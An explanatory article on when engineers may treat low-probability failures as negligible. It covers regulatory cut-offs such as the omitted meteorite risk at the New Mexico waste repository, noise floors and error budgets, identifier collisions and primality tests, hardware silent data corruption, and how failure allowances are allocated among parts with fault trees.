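# Treating improbable events as zero in engineering design: noise floors, error budgets and when low-probability failures can be ignored

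## What does it mean to treat a failure as impossible?

Engineers cannot design against everything that might go wrong, because the list has no end. In safety-critical work they usually stop at a stated probability, and they either leave less likely events out of their calculations or accept that they may happen. Regulators have written such levels into the rules for airliners, nuclear sites and rocket launches. Electronics and computing have related practices. A designer may ignore an error too small to stand out from the background error (the noise floor), or share a fixed allowance for failure among the parts of a system (an error budget). Describing all of this as treating improbable failures as impossible is loose, and it hides differences that matter a good deal if a number turns out to be wrong.

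The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, in southeastern New Mexico, holds radioactive waste in a bed of salt about 650 metres underground. The site's managers must predict how well it will contain the waste for 10,000 years, and they leave large meteorites out of that prediction. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Compliance Recertification Application 2019* (2019) gives the calculation behind that omission. An impact that digs a crater more than a kilometre wide could fracture the salt above the waste, even if the meteorite never reached the waste itself. Published estimates of how often such craters form differ by a factor of about twenty, and the department used the highest, 17 × 10⁻¹³ per square kilometre per year. That rate gives about 4 × 10⁻¹² hits a year on the ground directly above the repository, which measures 1.4 by 1.6 kilometres. Larger craters centred outside that area could also break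 the rock around the waste, and counting them raises the figure to 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, or 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ over 10,000 years.

The chance of a meteorite impact is about one in 1.8 million, nearly 180 times lower than the regulatory threshold of one in 10,000, so the department left it out. Nobody there thinks the event is impossible. The same document notes that cratering at any location "is inevitable given sufficient time", which at this rate means an average wait of some 18 billion years.

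### Leaving out, accepting, rounding

The department applied a cut-off to the meteorite, a probability below which an event drops out of the analysis. The cut-off for this site is in the US Code of Federal Regulations, under *Scope of performance assessments* (2006). Assessors "need not consider" events with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years. They must still list every event that might affect the site and record why they left any out. So they have to estimate how likely the meteorite is, but not what it would do to the waste.

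An acceptance limit, applied at the other end of the analysis, is the highest probability at which people will tolerate a failure they have analysed. For the same site, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Containment requirements* (2006), the total release of radioactive material over 10,000 years must have less than one chance in 10 of exceeding a set quantity, and less than one in 1,000 of exceeding ten times that quantity. The limits set how much danger may remain after the assessors have worked out the consequences of each remaining event.

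The cut-off is a thousand times smaller than the main acceptance limit. It needs to be much smaller because it applies to each event separately, and the probabilities of the omitted events add up. Ten omitted events, each with a probability just under one in 10,000 and each bad enough to release ten times the set quantity, would together use up the whole of the one-in-1,000 allowance. There are many candidates for omission, as the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Compliance Recertification Application Review* (2006) lists 237 features, events and processes that the department had to sort.

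For Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository in Nevada, the Code of Federal Regulations section *Are there limits on what DOE must consider in the performance assessments* forbids assessors to include events with less than one chance in 100 million per year. Over 10,000 years that comes to one in 10,000, the same as the New Mexico cut-off, but the New Mexico rule only permits assessors to leave such events out.

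Events can also be left out for reasons other than low probability. Hunter (1989), in *Events and Processes for Constructing Scenarios*, an early study for the New Mexico site, dismissed some events as physically unreasonable or too unlikely, and others because their consequences were negligible or because regulatory guidelines excluded them. The U.S. Department of Energy expects shallow lakes and flooded stream channels in the region over the next 10,000 years, but leaves them out because they would hardly affect the waste.

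Rounding to zero, by contrast, is only arithmetic. Suppose an analyst has added up the chances of several accidents and reached 0.01. Adding the meteorite makes it 0.01000056, and writing 0.01 does no harm. Rounding does harm if the zero is used in a later calculation. Over ten billion years, a rate of 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ a year gives an expected 0.56 impacts, but a rate rounded to zero gives none. Computers can also round to zero without anyone choosing it. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, for example, 1 − exp(−10⁻¹⁷) comes out as exactly 0.

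The US military has separate words for very unlikely and impossible. Its current system-safety standard is the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), also known by its number, MIL-STD-882E. In slides on that standard, the NDIA, a US defence-industry association, gives "improbable" as one level and "eliminated" as another, and reserves "eliminated" for hazards that are incapable of occurring. A designer can eliminate an explosion by taking out the explosive. No amount of multiplying small numbers together gets there. (Philosophers argue over a general form of the cut-off, the de minimis principle, on which anyone making a decision may ignore a small enough risk.)

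### Rates and exposure

A probability of failure means little without knowing how long, or how often, the failure has a chance to happen. For equipment that runs continuously, engineers usually quote a chance of failure per hour. For earthquakes and other external events, they tend to quote a chance per year. For equipment that mostly waits, such as an airbag or an emergency shutdown valve, they quote a chance per demand, meaning the fraction of times it fails to respond when needed. The number of hours, years or demands is called the exposure.

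Write λ for the failure rate and t for the exposure, and cut t into n short slices. The chance of a failure in any one slice is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λt) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

When λt is small, P is very nearly λt. This approximation overstates the chance of failure by half a percent at λt = 0.01 and by about 5 percent at 0.1. At λt = 1, the approximation gives 100 percent, while the true figure is 63 percent. λt is always the expected number of failures, but above 1 it can't be read as a probability. The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that what happens in one slice of time doesn't affect the next, so it suits random breakdowns better than parts that wear out.

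Suppose a machine has a failure rate of one in a million per hour. The chance that it fails in a given day is 24 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 42,000, and its owner can reasonably ignore it. If the machine runs continuously for ten years, the chance rises to 8.4 percent. If the manufacturer has sold 1,000 of these machines and they all run continuously, the fleet accumulates 8.76 million hours in one year, and the chance of no failures is about 1 in 6,400. Over five years, the manufacturer should expect around 44 failures, and the chance of none is about 10⁻¹⁹. The failure rate is the same in every case, but the owner can treat a failure on a given day as impossible, while the manufacturer can't treat failures across the fleet that way because the fleet runs for so many more hours.

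This is why the military standard defines each probability level twice, once for a single item and once for a fleet. The NDIA slides describe a "remote" hazard as unlikely but possible in the life of one item, and reasonably expected to occur across a fleet. The New Mexico rules show the same effect over time. Assessors there must assume a one-in-100 chance of mining in each century, which comes to a 63 percent chance of mining at least once over a hundred centuries.

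Per-demand failure figures often depend on an hourly failure rate and the time between tests. A shutdown valve can seize while it waits, a latent failure that nobody will notice until a test or an emergency. Suppose the valve seizes at a constant rate λ and technicians test it every T hours. An emergency at a random moment comes, on average, T/2 hours after the last test, so the chance that the valve does not respond is about λT/2. At one in a million per hour, that is 1 in 230 with a yearly test and about 1 in 2,700 with a monthly test. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on airliner systems from the US Federal Aviation Administration, similarly defines exposure time as the period from when someone last knew that the item worked to when they next know it.

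### Random failure, systematic failure and independence

All of this arithmetic concerns random failures, such as a cracked bearing or a dead capacitor. Nobody can predict when one will happen, but engineers can measure the failure rate by observing enough parts. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, the design or the software. Every copy of the product contains the mistake and fails when the right conditions arise. If those 1,000 machines share a software fault that appears on a certain date, the expected number of failures is zero the day before and 1,000 on the day itself, a pattern that no λ describes well. Engineers don't know whether such a fault exists or how often its trigger will occur, and counting worn-out bearings gives no information about either.

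Standards deal with this by calling for two kinds of evidence. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, contains a numerical failure target, but according to the equipment manufacturer ABB, the maker must also show "systematic capability", which depends on how people designed and built the system. The FAA likewise separates failures from errors. An error in requirements or design may cause a failure but does not count as one, and for complex systems the agency looks for a disciplined development process instead of an error rate. It also considers numerical estimates of crew and maintenance mistakes not currently feasible. A figure such as one in a billion per hour therefore does not cover every way a system can go wrong.

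Independence is the other assumption to check, because extremely small probabilities nearly always come from multiplication. The chance that every part in a chain survives is the product of the chances for each part, a rule that NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ship systems, traces to the German V-1 missile programme in the Second World War. The chances of failure can be multiplied in the same way. If each of two pumps has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on a mission and either can do the job alone, the chance of losing both is one in a million, provided that the failures are independent. But if one pump failure in twenty comes from something that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 20,000, which is fifty times higher. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single cause a common-cause failure.

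The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are independent, and designers must assume that any single element will fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability". The agency allows narrow exceptions, for instance where the physics of a supposed failure is wholly implausible. For single failures, then, airliner designers have almost no equivalent of the cut-off used to dismiss the meteorite.

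### Severity, and why the published limits do not line up

Safety rules combine a failure's probability with its severity. The FAA requires more harmful failures to be rarer. A failure that slightly increases the pilots' workload may be fairly common, but one that would kill several people may occur only about once in a billion flight hours. The military standard uses a grid to rate each combination of probability and severity. According to the NDIA, an improbable catastrophe and a negligible mishap that happens all the time are both rated "medium".

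Launch regulators include severity in the risk figure itself. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria* measures the danger of a rocket launch to the public in expected casualties, calculated by multiplying each possible number of casualties by its probability and adding the results. The 2019 text of an older launch rule in the Code capped the total at 1 × 10⁻⁴ per launch. A 1-in-10,000 chance of one casualty would reach that cap, as would a one-in-a-million chance of a hundred. A separate limit, still in the Code in February 2026, covers the chance of dangerous debris hitting an aircraft.

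| What the figure applies to | Figure | Unit | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner: a failure condition that would kill several people | about 10⁻⁹ or less | per flight hour | acceptance limit |
| Industrial safety function, IEC 61508 level 1 (the lowest), used rarely | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | per demand | acceptance limit |
| The same level, used often or continuously | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | per hour | acceptance limit |
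| Rocket launch: harm to the public (2019 text) | 10⁻⁴ | expected casualties per launch | acceptance limit |
| Rocket launch: dangerous debris hitting an aircraft | 10⁻⁶ | per launch | acceptance limit |
| New Mexico repository: release above the set quantity | 10⁻¹ | over 10,000 years | acceptance limit |
| New Mexico repository: event left out of the analysis | 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000 years | cut-off |
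| Yucca Mountain: event left out of the analysis | 10⁻⁸ | per year | cut-off |

The exponents run from −1 to −9, but they don't rank industries by how careful they are. The two IEC 61508 rows describe the same level of safety, yet their figures differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year. The choice of unit can also make a failure look rarer. The FAA normally calculates its hourly figure by dividing the chance of a failure on a typical flight by the length of that flight, so a fault that can only occur on landing looks five times rarer on ten-hour flights than on two-hour ones. Some of the levels also come more from habit than from calculation. According to the NDIA, the military standard's one in a million came from munitions work, and people chose it partly because it seemed "unapproachable".

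The laxest-looking row in the table, one chance in 10 over 10,000 years, is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour when spread evenly, which is almost exactly the airliner figure, the strictest-looking row. That does not make the two equally safe. The first figure covers a single repository in New Mexico, whereas the airliner figure applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, on every aircraft of the type, for as long as the type flies. A release above the repository's limit also would not necessarily kill anyone.

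## When is a small error lost among larger ones?

Assessors left meteorites out of the New Mexico analysis because their probability fell below a fixed threshold in the rules. Engineers also ignore effects that are tiny compared with a background error nobody can remove, called the noise floor, because eliminating those effects would make no noticeable difference. This argument comes from measurement, where it usually works well. Programmers also apply it to failures, where it needs more care.

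### Noise in measurement

Every electrical conductor carries a small random voltage because heat keeps its electrons moving. The power of this thermal noise is kTB, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and B is the bandwidth, the width of the frequency range the instrument accepts. At 290 K, the conventional room temperature, this is 4 × 10⁻²¹ watts per hertz of bandwidth.

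Radio engineers write that figure as −174 dBm per hertz. The unit dBm means decibels relative to one milliwatt, and each step of 10 is a factor of ten in power. A receiver with a 1 MHz bandwidth picks up a million times as much noise as one with a 1 Hz bandwidth, so its noise floor is −114 dBm. Cooling the receiver or narrowing the band lowers the floor, but better circuitry can't remove it at a given temperature and bandwidth. Interference at −134 dBm would add 1 percent to the noise power in that receiver, so an engineer has little reason to look for the source.

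Random errors also combine in a way that favours ignoring the small ones. Suppose a measurement has two sources of error with typical sizes (standard deviations) σ₁ and σ₂. The typical size σ of the total error follows from

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors and runs from −1 to 1. For independent errors ρ is zero, and the total is the square root of the sum of the squares. Errors of 10 and 1 give √101, or about 10.05, so the smaller error adds only half a percent. It adds so little because it has the opposite sign to the larger error about half the time and cancels part of it. An engineer drawing up an error budget for the instrument would therefore work on the larger error. Cutting it from 10 to 9 brings the total down to 9.06, while eliminating the smaller error altogether only brings it down to 10.

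Worst-case addition of errors of 10 and 1 gives 11, while taking the root of the sum of their squares gives 10.05. Engineers use worst-case addition when each error has a hard limit and the total must never exceed a set value. If ten parts are stacked in a row and each may be up to 0.1 mm too long or too short, the stack may be off by up to 1 mm. Taking the root of the sum of the squares gives 0.32 mm. A manufacturer who designs to the smaller figure can buy cheaper parts, but has to accept that a few assemblies won't fit.

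Combining errors by the root of the sum of their squares gives the wrong total when the errors share a cause. If a warm room stretches two parts together, ρ may be close to 1, and errors of 10 and 1 then add up to nearly 11. The method is also wrong for a bias, an error that is the same in every reading, because a bias doesn't cancel. Even when errors are independent and random, small ones can be ignored only if there are few of them. A hundred independent errors of size 1 have a combined size of 10, as large as the error they were assumed to be negligible beside.

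An effect below the noise floor is still there, and averaging can bring it out. Take a steady signal of 1 under random noise of 10. Averaging n independent readings leaves the signal alone and shrinks the noise to 10/√n, so after 10,000 readings the noise is down to 0.1 and the signal is ten times larger. (A bias of 1 would come through just as clearly, and nobody could tell it from the signal.)

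Satellite navigation depends on recovering signals weaker than the noise. A basic GPS signal reaches the ground at about −128.5 dBm, while the noise in a receiver with a 2 MHz bandwidth is about −111 dBm, more than 50 times stronger. The receiver can recover the signal because each satellite repeats a known pattern of 1,023 pluses and minuses every millisecond. It multiplies what it picks up by its own copy of the pattern and adds up the results. When the two patterns line up, the signal's contributions all add with the same sign, while the noise mostly cancels. After one millisecond, the signal is about 35 times stronger than the remaining noise.

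### Why rare failures are different

A measurement error of 1 barely affects any single reading when the noise is 10, whereas a rare failure usually has no effect but has its full effect when it happens.

Failures also can't cancel each other, since there is no such thing as a negative failure. Their probabilities add up, like those of the events left out of the New Mexico analysis. A hundred failures at one in a billion each make one in ten million. Someone who combined them by squares would get one in a hundred million, ten times too low. (Engineers who share out a permitted failure rate among the parts of a system add directly for the same reason.)

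An engineer can sometimes justify ignoring a rare failure because it adds little to a larger existing risk. If a system already has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing someone's data, an extra one in a billion raises that chance by one part in 100,000. This argument works only if both figures describe the same harm over the same exposure and the larger one can't be reduced. The number of small additions also matters, because 100,000 of them would double the risk.

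### Colliding identifiers and false primes

Programmers rely on this argument when they choose methods that can, in principle, give a wrong answer. Many databases label their records with universally unique identifiers (UUIDs), which are 128-bit numbers that any computer can generate without checking with a central register. In version 4 of the format, 122 of the bits are random, according to *RFC 9562* (2024) from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. Nothing prevents two computers from generating the same number, but the designers count on it not happening.

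The chance of such a collision is easy to estimate. Among n identifiers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about n²/2. If each identifier has b random bits, any given pair matches with probability 2⁻ᵇ. Adding over all the pairs gives

P ≈ n² / 2ᵇ⁺¹

For a billion identifiers with 122 random bits, that is 10¹⁸ / 2¹²³, or about 9 in 10²⁰.

Like λt for failure rates, the formula gives an expected number, here the number of matching pairs, and it overstates the probability of at least one match once the result is no longer small. For example, 23 people form 253 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with the same birthday is 253/365, or 0.69, but the probability of at least one shared birthday is 51 percent.

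Because the formula squares the number of identifiers, collisions become likely sooner than most people expect. A thousand times more identifiers make a collision a million times more likely. The number of bits matters even more. With 64 random bits, a billion identifiers have a 2.7 percent chance of a collision, which is too large to ignore. The formula also covers hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a fixed number of bits that look random. With a 160-bit hash, the chance that any two of a billion different files share a hash by accident is about 3 × 10⁻³¹.

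Cryptographic software accepts a similar risk when it looks for prime numbers hundreds of digits long. The usual method is the Miller–Rabin test. To test an odd number N, the program writes N − 1 as 2ˢ × d, with d odd, and picks a random number a, called the base. It divides aᵈ by N and takes the remainder, then squares that remainder up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder again after each squaring. If N is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is N − 1, so if neither happens, N is certainly composite.

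A composite number can pass a round of the Miller–Rabin primality test, depending on the base chosen. For example, 221 is 13 × 17, but it passes with base 174. Dividing 174⁵⁵ and 174¹¹⁰ by 221 leaves remainders of 47 and 220, and the number passes because the second remainder is 221 − 1. With base 137, the remainders are 188 and 205, which proves that 221 is composite. Any odd composite number above 9 passes with at most a quarter of the possible bases. If the bases are chosen independently, the chance that a composite number passes all k rounds is therefore at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is about 10⁻¹² for 20 rounds and 8 × 10⁻²⁵ for 40.

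The bound on the chance that a number which passed is composite is higher than that, because composites are much more common than primes. Random odd numbers of 1,024 bits include about 354 composites for every prime, which raises the bound about 354 times, to 3 × 10⁻²² after 40 rounds. Some methods can prove that a number is prime, but they take longer. Programmers who skip them can argue that a proof is only as reliable as the computer that runs it.

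### How often computers get it wrong

Programmers often say that a collision is less likely than a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field*, give fault rates for memory chips in service from two vendors. One vendor's chips developed 72 faults per billion hours, of which 39 percent were probably transient, the kind people blame on stray particles. The other's developed 96, of which 28 percent were probably transient. At either rate, a module with 18 chips would have about one transient fault every 230 years.

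Whether cosmic rays cause many of these is less clear. Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues (2024), in *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays*, compared the memory errors of two computer clusters in Barcelona with neutron counts from a monitoring station and found no sign of any influence. Their machines stood only 100 metres above sea level, and they recommend repeating the analysis higher up, where the atmosphere gives less shielding. (At cruising altitude the question is more pressing, and in 2025 Airbus named solar radiation as a possible cause of a sudden loss of height in an A320.)

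Defective processors now look like a bigger problem than particles. They can cause silent data corruption, in which the hardware computes a wrong result without signalling an error. In an early example from Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021), a processor returned 1 instead of 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁻³, which is about 0.75. As a result, some decompressed files were cut short. *Cores that don't count*, a Google paper from the same year, calls processor cores that develop such faults "mercurial". These cores are extremely rare, but in a large fleet of servers they turn up often enough to stand out as a separate problem.

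Newer figures put the proportion of such chips at around one in a thousand. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report between 318 and 1,857 per million across 11 of Google's computing platforms, and they regard these as lower bounds because their tests can't catch everything. Meta (2025) gives about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical figure of one per million for bit flips caused by particles. Meta gives no time period for either figure, so they are better read as a comparison than as rates.

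*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct count of incidents in language-model training. A detector ran inside ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours (GPUs are the processors that do most of the computation) and caught 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs.

| Device and event | Expected events per billion device-hours |
|---|---|
| Memory chip, probably transient fault | 27 to 28 |
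| Memory chip, any fault | 72 to 96 |
| GPU in language-model training, detected silent corruption | about 510 |
| Average server processor, wrong output (if one in 1,000 is defective) | about 820 |
| Server processor known to be defective, wrong output | 820,000 (median) |

The fourth row is a rough estimate. It is the median error rate that Mitra and colleagues measured on known bad processors, divided by 1,000 on the assumption that only one processor in a thousand makes errors.

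A program that generates a million identifiers per second needs about 17 minutes to generate a billion. In that time, an average processor has a chance of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of producing a wrong output, which is more than two trillion times the chance of a collision. Even if only one wrong output in a million damaged a record, hardware errors would still be a far greater danger than collisions, so there would be no point in adding more random bits to the identifiers.

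If a primality test takes a hundredth of a second, the chance that a hardware error gives a wrong output during it is about 2 × 10⁻¹², and 20 rounds are enough to bring the Miller–Rabin bound below that. But an arithmetic slip in the middle of a round would almost always make a prime look composite, in which case the program just tries another number. The hardware would have to go wrong in a much more particular way to make a composite number pass. The chance of that is well below 2 × 10⁻¹², so extra rounds may still be worth running.

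### A background that engineers can partly remove

Silent corruption is also concentrated in a few bad devices, unlike thermal noise. Lei and colleagues could reproduce every incident on the GPU where it had first occurred. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 37 interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical errors on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta, all traced to seven host machines. So few real processors have an error rate near the average in the table. A healthy one makes far fewer errors, while a typical defective one gives a wrong output about every 51 days of running. Repeating a calculation on the same bad chip may not give an independent result.

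Operators can lower this background by finding and removing bad devices. In the ByteDance deployment, 13 of the 18 incidents fell in the first half of the period and five in the second, as the faulty GPUs left the pool. But operators can't eliminate the background completely. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance, and found that only a quarter of the faults showed up in testing before deployment. Another 40 percent appeared after about a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of defective devices, partly because some faults depend on the exact data. When the researchers replayed the work that had first exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

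The remainder is hard to ignore at scale. At the rate Lei and colleagues observed, a single GPU would run for more than 200 years between incidents, but a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Zheng and colleagues cite a similar figure from Google, which sees such events every one to two weeks in its clusters of AI chips.

According to Meta, the randomness in language model training drowns out wrong numbers in only a limited subset of cases. A corrupted value can spread from one GPU to the rest of the cluster, and the errors can build up for weeks or months before anyone notices. Salpekar and colleagues describe a case in which the trouble came down to only 32 of two trillion parameters, but these had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Of the 18 incidents at ByteDance, 15 caused no visible training failure. Some of those may have done no harm, but the lack of a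 visible failure isn't enough to establish that.

Hardware faults can also hide faults in software. In March 2026 the Mozilla engineer gabrielesvelto posted figures from a week of Firefox crash reports. About 25,000 of some 470,000 reports showed signs of a flipped bit, and the engineer put the true share at up to 10 percent because the detection method is conservative. Among users who ran a memory test after a crash, the test found one genuine hardware fault for every two suspected cases, even though it runs for at most three seconds. Computers with bad memory crash more often, so they make up a larger share of crash reports than of all computers.

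A phone app developer replied with the rule "one crash is zero crashes" for new releases, meaning that nobody investigates a new kind of crash until it has happened at least twice. The noise determines this cut-off. The rule works for the same reason that averaging does, since a real bug in a widely used app will normally recur, while a random bit flip will probably not produce the same crash twice. But the rule ignores severity, so a bug that wiped a user's data once in ten million sessions could go uninvestigated for a long time.

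### Bad randomness and deliberate attack

The collision formula assumes that the b bits are random. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed code from its copy of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, after a debugging tool flagged it. That code fed unpredictable data into the random number generator. Without it, only the process number varied from one run to the next, and it had at most 32,768 possible values. Each type and length of key therefore had only about 32,768 possible versions on a given kind of processor.

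The number of random bits, b in the formula, had dropped to 15. That reduced the number of identifiers needed for an even chance of a collision to about 213, from almost three billion billion with 122 bits. An attacker could also generate all the possible keys and try them one by one. The keys looked random, and the flaw went unnoticed until May 2008. Hardware error rates don't cover systematic failures like this one.

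The argument also fails when an adversary searches for the rare case instead of waiting for it. SHA-1 is a hash function with a 160-bit output, so the chance of an accidental collision among a billion files is about 3 × 10⁻³¹. Yet in 2017 Marc Stevens and colleagues at CWI Amsterdam and Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Trying files at random would have taken about 2⁸⁰ hash computations. By exploiting weaknesses in the function's design, they needed only about 2⁶³, roughly 100,000 times fewer. The estimate for accidental collisions was still correct, but it didn't apply to files built to collide. For a similar reason, the IETF tells programmers not to assume that UUIDs are hard to guess, and forbids using them to grant access to anyone who holds one.

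Primality tests have the same weakness. A random composite number hardly ever passes even one round of Miller–Rabin, so OpenSSL used to run very few rounds on large numbers. In 2018 Martin Albrecht and colleagues constructed 2,048-bit composite numbers that OpenSSL, in its default configuration, accepted as prime one time in 16, although its advertised error rate was 2⁻⁸⁰. If the program picks its bases at random, a composite passes k rounds with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ, even if an attacker chose it. That limit is one in 16 for the two rounds OpenSSL ran, and 40 rounds would have lowered it to 2⁻⁸⁰.

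## How is an allowance for failure divided among parts?

A limit on how often a whole system may fail does not set a target for any one part. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a handbook on the reliability of electronic equipment, gives the example of a truck that must run for an average of 1,000 hours between failures. That figure doesn't help the people designing the transmission until someone decides how many of the truck's failures the transmission may cause. Engineers call this division of the limit among parts "allocation" or "apportionment".

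Allocation starts from an overall target, which can be very broad. Adams's *Reliability Allocation*, a note from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, uses the requirement that the chance of safe crew return over the life of an entire programme exceed 0.99. Designers then list the failure conditions, the states of the whole system that would breach the target, and give each a share of the allowance. They divide each share among the equipment that could cause that condition, and later check the design against these shares. The FAA draws this process for airliners as a V, with assessments going down from the aircraft to its systems while the design takes shape and back up to the aircraft once the design is final.

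An imaginary flight-control function has two identical channels, A and B, either of which can do the job alone. Each channel consists of a sensor, a computer and a motor, and needs all three. A flight lasts one hour. Losing both channels would be catastrophic, so the probability of this must not exceed 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. British regulators got that limit by dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among an assumed hundred catastrophic conditions.

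### Adding and multiplying

When every part must work, the parts' reliabilities, meaning their chances of getting through the flight, multiply. At a constant failure rate λ, a part's reliability over t hours is exp(−λt), and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the failure rates add:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

The allowances for the sensor, the computer and the motor must therefore add up to no more than the allowance for the channel.

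For redundant parts, such as the two pumps that could each do the job alone, the probabilities of failure multiply instead, provided that no shared cause links the failures. If two such parts each fail at a rate of λ per hour, the probability that both fail during a flight of t hours is about (λt)², or λ²t per flight hour. On a one-hour flight, they meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ if each has a failure rate of at most about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

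Suppose the designers allow each channel a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, to leave some margin. The chance of losing both in a one-hour flight is about 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the limit. On a ten-hour flight the chance is about 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, which equals the limit and leaves no margin.

### Checking the design with a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure condition and works down to the failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough to cause the failure above, and an AND gate joins them when all of them are needed. In the tree for the flight-control function, an AND gate at the top joins the loss of channel A and the loss of channel B. Under each loss, an OR gate joins failures of that channel's sensor, computer and motor.

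The branches lead to nine pairs of failures that would disable the function, such as A's sensor with B's motor. Engineers call each pair a minimal cut set, a combination of failures that is just sufficient to cause the failure condition. Multiplying the two probabilities in each pair and adding the nine products gives (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)², which is again 10⁻¹⁰.

Adding the probabilities of the cut sets slightly overstates the risk, because more than one cut set can occur on the same flight. The exact formula corrects for every possible overlap, but for 30 cut sets it has more than a billion terms, according to *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, an article on the mathematics website MathPages. Engineers therefore often use the simple sum, which errs on the safe side.

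The FAA's guidance includes an example with seven cut sets and a flight of two and a half hours. They add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, just inside the limit. Nearly half of that comes from a single pair, in which one of the two items can stay broken for up to 1,000 hours before anyone checks it. (A 2024 rule restricts such pairs separately.)

### A channel that fails unnoticed

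The same thing can happen to the two-channel system. Suppose channel B is on standby and gives no sign when it fails, so that only an inspection every 1,000 flight hours reveals the failure. As with the shutdown valve, the chance that B has already failed averages λT/2, where T is the interval between inspections. Here that is one in 200. The aircraft loses the function if A fails while B is already dead, and the average rate is

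λ × λT/2 = 10⁻⁵ × 5 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is 50 times the limit and 500 times the earlier figure, although neither channel fails more often than before. The figure is higher because a failure of B now lasts for hundreds of flights instead of one.

The FAA's example uses the full λT for a hidden failure instead of the average. Using λT would put the two-channel system at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit. That figure is the risk on the last flight before an inspection, so it is a cautious substitute for the average.

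If both channels could fail unnoticed, an average flight would have about a 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ chance of ending with neither working. MathPages derives the formula for this case, (λT)²/3. This is larger than (λT)²/4, the product of the two channels' average failure probabilities of λT/2, because both probabilities rise together as the inspection approaches.

When only B's failures are hidden, the designers can get back under the limit by inspecting B about every 20 hours, or by adding a monitor that immediately reports at least 98 percent of its failures. Making the channels more reliable is much harder, because with inspections still every 1,000 hours, both would have to fail about seven times less often.

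### Three ways to choose the shares

The designers still have to divide each channel's allowance of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or ten failures per million hours, among its three parts. The simplest method is to give each part an equal share, 3.3 failures per million hours. This needs no data, so it can be used at the start of a project. But it ignores how hard each share is to meet, which the US Department of Defense calls a prime weakness. A motor with moving parts may never get as low as 3.3, while a simple computer may do better without effort.

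The ARINC method, named after the company Aeronautical Radio, Incorporated, divides the allowance in proportion to past failure rates:

λᵢ* = λ* × λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

Here λ* is the allowance for the whole, λᵢ is the past rate of part i and λᵢ* is its share. If earlier sensors, computers and motors failed 6, 2 and 8 times per million hours, their total of 16 has to fall to the allowed 10, so each part's failure rate has to fall by 37.5 percent. The method assumes that this reduction is equally achievable for all three. It also gives the largest allowance to the part with the worst record, even if that part did badly only because nobody had tried to improve it.

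The AGREE method comes from the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment, which the US military set up in the 1950s. It uses complexity and importance instead of past failures:

λᵢ* = nᵢ × (−ln R) / (N × wᵢ × tᵢ)

R is the required reliability of the whole system, nᵢ is the number of components in part i, N is the total number of components and tᵢ is how long part i operates. The importance wᵢ is the probability that the system fails if part i fails. Suppose the sensor has 10 components, the computer 60 and the motor 30. If all three are essential, their allowances are 1, 6 and 3 failures per million hours. If the system keeps working in nine out of ten sensor failures, the sensor's importance drops to 0.1 and its allowance rises to 10 failures per million hours.

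| Failures per million hours | Past rate | Equal shares | ARINC | AGREE, all parts essential | AGREE, sensor importance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 6 | 3.3 | 3.75 | 1 | 10 |
| Computer | 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 6 | 6 |
| Motor | 8 | 3.3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 19 |

The computer's allowance is nearly five times larger under AGREE than under ARINC. AGREE would allow the computer to fail three times as often as it did before, but would require a motor far more reliable than any earlier one. Counting components wrongly treats a resistor and a bearing as equally likely to fail.

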